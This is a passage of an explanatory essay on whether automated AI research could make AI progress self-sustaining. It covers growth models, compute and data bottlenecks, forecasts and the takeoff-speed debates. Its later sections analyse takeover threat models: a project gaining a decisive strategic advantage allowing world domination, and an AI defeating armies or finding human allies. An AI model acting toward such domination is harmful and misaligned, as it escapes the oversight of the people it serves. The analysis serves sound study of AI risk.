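Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more compute, he estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, far above the threshold.

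In simulations that varied all the inputs, efficiency passed its test 56 percent of the time and capability 85 percent, but both passed in only 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Progress never became self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

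The capability estimate is probably less secure than its margin suggests. METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas people still make most of the decisions about what AI developers should work on. Such a decision might take a person an hour and still be beyond a system that can finish a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could limit progress even if both conditions were met.

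### How much each improvement helps research

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other side. They ask how much a better model would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself. They measure model improvements in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their answer is about 15 percent more research productivity per point. It comes from the following steps:

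1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.
2. Research effort, which includes people and compute, has also roughly tripled each year. Algorithms would therefore need another threefold rise in effort to keep improving at the same rate.
3. Across past models, ECI has risen by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grew by a factor of 2.7 (e, the base of natural logarithms). If better algorithms help as much as more compute, a threefold gain in efficiency is worth about 7 points.
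4. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort without any help from new staff or chips. This requires a gain of about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with actual productivity gains. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). This is well below the 15 percent threshold, so they conclude that AI progress probably isn't self-sustaining yet.

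The conclusion changes if algorithms improve faster than they assume. The threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, multiplied by the growth rate of research effort and divided by that of efficiency. Keeping everything else the same and putting in other estimates of algorithmic progress gives:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain in research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
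| 10-fold | 7% |

If progress is tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the observed 9 percent would already be enough for research to keep accelerating without more inputs. The threshold is about sevenfold progress a year, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

Tenfold progress fits poorly with some other figures, though. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, the third step predicts that the best ECI score will rise by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI has measured 14. With threefold progress, the prediction is about 18, which is closer. But compute for the leading models may have grown more slowly since 2024. If it hadn't grown at all, the prediction with tenfold progress would be 15 points a year, close to the measured 14.

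Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows fivefold a year, the threshold is about 11 percent even with tenfold algorithmic progress, so the observed 9 percent again falls short.

The observed figure is at least as uncertain as the threshold. It falls to 6 percent per point if the fourfold estimate is reduced to 2.7-fold to allow for the overconfidence in METR's trial. If labour made up half of research effort and chips the rest, a fourfold gain for researchers would yield only about 4 percent per point.

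But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 17 percent, more than any threshold in the table except the highest. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is most useful for showing what to measure. For instance, a developer could give some research teams a new model several weeks before others and compare how much each group achieved.

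### Narrow and broad capabilities

Using a single score such as ECI assumes that all abilities improve together. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where they don't, distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at making AI training more efficient without improving nearly as fast at running a business or treating patients.

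A narrow acceleration is plausible because AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check their work. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to reach mathematics and much of programming too, so it would have effects outside AI companies. Narrow progress could also become broad if the systems discovered, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples while in use.

An acceleration might end quickly if AI can improve only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50. Overall efficiency therefore can't more than double unless AI also learns to improve the other process. A similar limit applies to any method that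 is already close to its theoretical best. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, improving the code can't make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

The distinction makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A developer might report that its systems were improving training efficiency by more each quarter, while customers noticed little change in most of their work. Whether this would be dangerous depends on which abilities improved. Hacking might be one of them, because it is closely related to programming and a system can often check whether an attack has worked.

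### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The discussion so far has assumed that AI improves only software, on a fixed supply of chips. In practice, AI systems could also help design better chips and build more of them, and their earnings could pay for both. Compute would then grow, so the acceleration wouldn't be strictly self-sustaining, but AI would be causing the growth. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of these three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

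Several loops together can make progress accelerate even if none could alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the loops' contributions add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. For example, if the software loop contributes 0.7 and extra spending on compute and data contributes 0.4, the total is 1.1. The same reasoning applies to a single company, which can spend its income from a better model on chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already.

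In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse these loops using a model where discoveries in one field make research in others more productive. They find that automating research can overcome diminishing returns through discoveries that help other fields and through economic growth that pays for more research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is automated, output becomes infinite within six years.

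As in the 15-year case above, the date shows where the equations break down, not when to expect infinite output. The more informative finding is that so little automation outside software is enough to produce this result. Bottlenecks don't overturn it, provided that AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. That condition matters a lot, because the tasks that are hardest for AI to take over may also be the ones the rest of the economy depends on.

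Progress can also feed back between companies, so in Burtsev's model the whole industry can pass the threshold even if no single developer does. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other company's improvements, through publications, staff who change jobs or the use of each other's models. The number for the pair is then 1.1, which is above 1, so improvements compound. Testing either company alone would not detect this.

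The broader loops are slower than the software loop. A developer can start using a better algorithm in its next experiment, but more chips require factories, equipment and electricity. Economic loops also depend on broad capabilities, because customers pay for useful work rather than for efficient training. If capabilities improved only in narrow areas, AI companies would have less extra income to spend on chips.

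## Limits from experiments, data, chips and training time

Once AI systems did the research, a developer could multiply its research labour within weeks by running more copies of them. It couldn't multiply its chips or its best data nearly as fast, and a training run would still take weeks or months. Any of these limits could slow or stop an acceleration even if λ ÷ β were above 1, because that condition treats labour as the only input to research.

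### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers seldom know whether an idea will improve a model until they have trained one with it, which takes chips. If a developer had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might be waiting for results. They could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop failures early, but eventually they would have little waste left to remove.

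How soon that point comes depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. Economists often model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the pace of research has a ceiling.

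To find the ceiling, set K to 1, give both inputs equal weight and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves Y = 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ρ at −0.5, it is 0.5^(−2), or 4. The same formula gives the speed-up from smaller increases in labour:

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
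| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 4 |

The first tenfold increase in labour has almost the same effect in every column, so it would be hard to estimate the ceiling from early results. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had two thirds of the weight, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of 32.

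In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, range from −1.2 to −0.15 for other kinds of production. If these values applied to AI research, and compute and cognitive labour had equal weights, adding labour alone could make research at most about 2 to 100 times as fast, depending on ρ. One estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, implies a limit of about six times.

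A ceiling would also change the condition for acceleration. If research can't go any faster while ideas keep getting harder to find, progress must eventually slow down. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for each case. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ):

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute and the condition is still λ > β.
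- If σ is exactly 1 (so ρ is 0), λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research effort. With labour's share at one third, the central estimate of λ ÷ β for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.
- If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

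### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. If each is useless without the other, compute per employee should hardly have changed.

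A study using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58. This would mean that labour and compute are good substitutes and that a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more near-frontier experiments.

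The data can't show which answer is right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute. That made the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run the same every year, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also fits poorly with the estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

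### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson has several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could raise that ratio many thousandfold. Estimates of ρ are also higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

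The estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If that is right, a ceiling of four is too low, but the figure is a guess from a small survey about a hypothetical company.

Another reply is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number doesn't rise, because the frontier moves too. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Davidson responds that algorithms have kept improving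 over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after considering what unlimited labour could do and discussing it with AI researchers. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Because he derives this range from an intuition about the ceiling, it is not independent evidence that the ceiling is high. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

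### Testing the limit directly

TasteVal, a test published in 2026 by P-Zero Research, measured how far good judgement can replace experiments. It gave AI models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same programming agent ran the experiments for every model. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of human experts with 2.3 times less experimental compute. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

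In the production function, a saving of this kind has the same effect as extra chips. If every experiment became 2.3 times as informative, a ceiling of 4 would rise to 9.2. But TasteVal uses problems chosen for their quick, easily checked results, and the quality of the models' final results was doubling only every 14.6 months. Reaching known results with fewer trials is useful, but a developer would also have to find new results for its progress to accelerate.

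A developer could measure the limit better by randomly assigning different compute budgets to similar research teams, some with many more AI agents than others. If compute were the binding limit, extra agents would soon stop adding useful results, while extra chips would keep helping. The developer would also have to check whether the best ideas worked in a full-sized training run. Outsiders can rarely do that, because one such test can cost as much as training a leading model.

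### Improvements that need larger training runs

Even if AI systems needed few experiments, their discoveries might not help much without larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traces most past gains in training efficiency to two changes that help more in larger runs.

The switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer was the more important of the two changes. In small experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to a large training run of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to an early form of the Transformer. The other change, training smaller models on more text as DeepMind recommended in 2022, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that size.

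The current version of the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, about half the 6,930-fold estimate in an earlier version. The two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

Developers could therefore have measured rapid progress without discovering much, by using an old discovery in larger training runs. Suppose a developer trains a series of ever-larger Transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

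This could determine whether a developer with a fixed supply of chips can set off a software intelligence explosion. If efficiency had grown only half as fast without larger training runs, the estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to 0.95, just below the threshold. If only the remaining 12 percent of progress had been available, the estimate would fall to about 0.2. Forethought generally expects bottlenecks to be weak, but concedes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that this bottleneck could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion.

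The finding also weakens Davidson's point about near-frontier experiments. Algorithms may have seemed to improve steadily over the past decade partly because training runs were growing, and runs would stop growing if compute were fixed. A shortage of chips could also prevent discoveries, because a method that helps greatly in a large run may seem to help little, or even do harm, in a small one.

The evidence is too limited to support using 12 percent as a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results to runs that used many thousands of times as much compute. They didn't experiment with better training data, and they left out reasoning models and everything discovered after 2023. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might also find methods suited to a fixed scale. If gains require larger runs, they should soon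 stop when training compute is held constant, even if a developer runs many more experiments.

### How much of the progress is better data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that better data probably explains much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He estimated this progress at tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs seem too similar to explain such a difference.

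Their training data differ much more. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, generate their own, and pay for demonstrations and practice tasks. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Distillation can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving for a developer that has no teacher.

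Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on larger runs do. If he is right, a developer with a fixed supply of chips could keep making progress by improving its data.

These findings change estimates of λ ÷ β in opposite directions. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the estimate roughly doubles, because ln 10 is about twice ln 3. If half of that progress depends on larger training runs, the estimate returns to about its original value. Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he still gave about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. This is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 percent, although Ho is much more worried about compute.

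### Data beyond what people can supply

If better data has driven much of the progress in AI, developers need to know whether the data can keep improving once AI surpasses the people who produce it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, but no expert can demonstrate how to do research better than the best researchers do it.

Above that level, AI systems would have to create the data themselves. They could think about a problem for a long time and train their successors on the best answers, or set tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Both methods take compute that the developer could otherwise use for experiments.

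New methods would cause another shortage of training data. Today's models understand Transformers well partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invented a replacement, its successor would have no such material to learn from. A few papers by the inventor wouldn't be enough, because current models need far more examples than people do. The successor might therefore be worse at research with the new method than its predecessor was with the old one, until the developer generated enough examples or found a way for the model to learn from fewer.

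Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion took. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 12, 10 and 8 months, and each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 15 and 12 months, so each is still quicker than the one before.

But the conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it were 50 percent for the first improvement, 100 percent for the second and 150 percent for the third, the improvements would take 18, 20 and 20 months, and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect about the same lack of examples for each new method. The assumption that data will be equally hard to improve at every level has less support, because more advanced work may be harder to judge.

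If AI progress slows once training data is close to the best that people can produce, it should already have slowed in the areas where that is true. Forethought thinks it's plausible that progress hasn't slowed there, which would suggest that the effect is small. A clearer warning sign would be if new models did worse with methods invented by earlier models than with older, well-documented methods.

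A lack of data could also delay AI in the rest of the economy, where AI companies don't control the workplaces. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have over 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from. Many employers would refuse, because their private data sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects most to agree eventually, in return for high payments or exclusive use of the resulting AI.

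### Why growth need not reach infinity

Jones's growth model leaves out the time needed to turn a discovery into a better AI system. In that model, any sustained acceleration leads to infinite efficiency on a definite date, such as the 15-year limit in the earlier example. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation, since growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite on every date.

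Suppose a system's ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. It will eventually overtake anything that grows at a constant rate, however high, but after any number of months it will have grown only by a finite factor.

Ord's argument depends on generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. Suppose each round takes three months and squares the system's ability, starting from 2. The ability is 4 after three months, 16 after six, 256 after nine and 65,536 after a year. The system can complete only four rounds a year however large the gains become, so its ability can't become infinite in that time.

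Growth can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement finish before then, so the time each round takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no such date, even though each round is shorter than the last. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, so larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

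Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI system might need only seconds to improve its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. But if the model itself didn't change, rewriting its scaffold would probably soon stop helping.

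Ord therefore considers three phases of growth more realistic. Growth would speed up while AI shortens each round, settle into a very fast exponential once rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off as systems approach some limit on their abilities.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't make growth safe. If each generation tripled efficiency, six-month generations would increase it ninefold in a year, and one-month generations would increase it about 530,000-fold. Ord also points out that doing research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

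His results imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise from the usual measurements. Returns above 1 over a limited period are some evidence of one, but returns can change later. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. If time were the binding limit, generation times would stop falling even as AI took over more of the work. Model release dates are only a rough substitute, because a developer can release several improved versions of a model without repeating its pre-training.

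### Retraining each model from scratch

A better training method helps only when a developer uses it to train a model. If each new model has to be trained from scratch, and each run takes 100 days like that of the hypothetical first system, a developer could train fewer than four generations a year, even if the research between runs took no time.

The developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If a better method halves the compute needed for a model of a given ability, the same chips can train that model in half the time, provided the work can be split among them well enough. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow the acceleration. Without retraining, software efficiency might have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining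 would require a sixth doubling to halve the length of training runs, so the acceleration would take about 20 percent longer.

The same article gets a much larger delay from a simple simulation in which training runs still last 100 days when AI takes over research. The table shows how long the simulated software takes to reach infinity, where the model breaks down:

| Doublings needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | With retraining |
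|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long in this case, or about twice as long if the first run lasts 30 days. The 20 percent estimate assumes that developers have already shortened their runs as research sped up, so the larger delays are more relevant if automation comes suddenly.

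Both calculations make an explosion within a few weeks seem less likely, but neither supports the view that retraining would prevent acceleration. The main exception would be improvements that don't require a new model, such as better tools, further training of an existing model or cheaper ways to run it. If those were large enough, the length of a full training run would matter much less.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

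Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about these limits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven scientists at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI.

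Only two researchers clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen for themselves earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have reason to impress investors.

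The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. The interviews also predate the models of 2026.

METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting its progress, and ten "superforecasters", who had done very well in forecasting competitions on other subjects. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among the AI experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

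When METR asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their median probabilities of acceleration were 20.5 and 18 percent. This assumption removed most of their disagreement about acceleration, though both still thought it unlikely. They still disagreed about the consequences, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use in a year. For every such event, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the groups were small and members' forecasts sometimes differed by several factors of ten.

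Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much higher probability for a different event in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He wrote in May that there was at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. He based this on public information, mainly trends in benchmark scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He put the chance for 2027 at 30 percent.

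By October, Clark thought that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he was persuaded by TasteVal and by recent mathematical results that looked creative. TasteVal supports part of his view, since it measures how well models design and interpret experiments. But the models neither chose which problems to study nor trained a successor.

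Clark's 60 percent is compatible with the 20 percent from METR's experts, because he was estimating when AI could build a successor and they were estimating whether progress would become three times as fast. A system might be able to build its successor but still need months of training and most of its developer's chips. The deadlines also help explain why Clark's number is higher, since a system that appeared late in 2028 would count towards his estimate but would have almost no time to speed up progress before 2029.

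## Whether the first developer's lead grows or closes

If rivals match human-level AI within months, several developers will soon have comparable systems. But if the first system greatly speeds up AI research, its developer may be far ahead again by then. Whether the lead lasts depends largely on whether advances in AI research stay with the developer that makes them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

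In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether the first developer's lead would grow or close, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means extremely rapid self-improvement by an AI.

Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull ahead. In *Hard takeoff*, he compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes savings grow exponentially. People have improved technology without redesigning their own brains, but an AI could improve the intelligence that does the research. He thought this process would either stall or accelerate rapidly, because anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He expected the main acceleration to begin once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

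He also thought the gains would stay inside one system, because AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. If two AIs formed their own concepts of an apple, they would in effect store them in different languages. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code.

Hanson replied by citing Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and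 users.

He expected AI to develop in the same way. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most basic design features) from its content (its many small, separable parts). If progress came mostly from content and developers shared common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

Hanson also doubted that there were enough big insights to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold. He guessed that an AI would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^20, or about 66 doublings, to go from insignificance to taking over the world. Yudkowsky answered that people might spend years bringing an AI to the critical point, after which it would need to grow by a factor of only 100 to a million to develop advanced nanotechnology.

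Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion would be fast enough for his argument even if it took two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed after the first year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had been done before.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of what makes a lead grow. Hanson listed unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks and shared standards make a lead shrink. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output as an input to its own work.

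### What later events show about their premises

Events have supported Hanson's view of sharing more than Yudkowsky's. Most language models are now Transformers, and developers can distil one model into another of a different design. As Yudkowsky expected, they still can't move weights from one design into another, but they rarely need to.

The evidence on big insights is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to two changes, so a few insights mattered a great deal. But Google and DeepMind published them, and other developers used them. If Ho is right that much of the remaining progress comes from better data, content has also mattered a great deal.

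Hanson and Yudkowsky were also both wrong about what building capable AI would take. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Today's models aren't human-level, but they got much of their broad ability roughly that way. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed AI could think faster than a person on a midsize computer cluster, after learning from a small group of programmers. Leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips. A project that size is hard to hide, although outsiders may not know how good its latest model is.

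Progress in 2026 looks like the middle course that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. By August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, yet OpenAI's best models were improving only about 17 percent faster than the earlier industry trend. Yudkowsky could reply that researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas, so AI hasn't reached the point where he expected an intelligence explosion.

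### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the largest kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages that would allow complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, a project with a lead of a few months would finish before any rival began. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, a rival several months behind would go through nearly all of the transition at the same time as the leader.

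*Superintelligence 6* explains that Bostrom's model also includes a "crossover", the point after which most of an AI's improvement comes from its own work. KatjaGrace (2014) noted in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of his book, that before the crossover most improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI. A runaway lead would therefore be much more likely after the crossover than before it.

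One estimate in that discussion was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive, raising its output to $10 trillion, to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, added that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Leading developers have since become much larger. Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $40 billion, so a 250-fold gain would bring it to the same output.

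A project might not need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the armies that might stop it. One participant gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. An AI might find human allies too, but because the Spaniards had this help, their conquests are weak evidence that better technology is enough.

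The United States, however, had the atomic bomb for four years before anyone else and didn't use it to take over the world. Participants disagreed about whether it could have, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had already survived enormous losses. A government may also decline to use an advantage because failure would be so damaging. Christiano thought states were more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant company than to be defeated by it.

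### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the economy and be almost as useful to an army. When the leader built the more powerful AI, it would therefore face rivals who already had very powerful AI, in a world that had begun to adapt.

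Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be much faster than ordinary growth, since an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that a slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but that the outcome would depend mostly on competition among many parties, with nobody in overall control.

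Yudkowsky objected that slightly worse technology can have far less effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss several of his examples. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Chimpanzees have, by Yudkowsky's estimate, at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10 percent of the impact.

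Christiano answered the last example by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful. If Yudkowsky is right, a rival with 95 percent of the leader's methods might have only a small fraction of the leader's power.

So far, developers a few months behind the leaders have had models nearly as useful for much ordinary work, which fits Christiano's view better. Some abilities have also jumped suddenly, as hacking did in April 2026, but two companies made that jump in the same month. World output can't settle the argument yet. It hasn't doubled in four years, but Yudkowsky expected growth to stay close to trend until a sudden end, partly because regulation delays the use of new technology.

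### What happens when the leader speeds up

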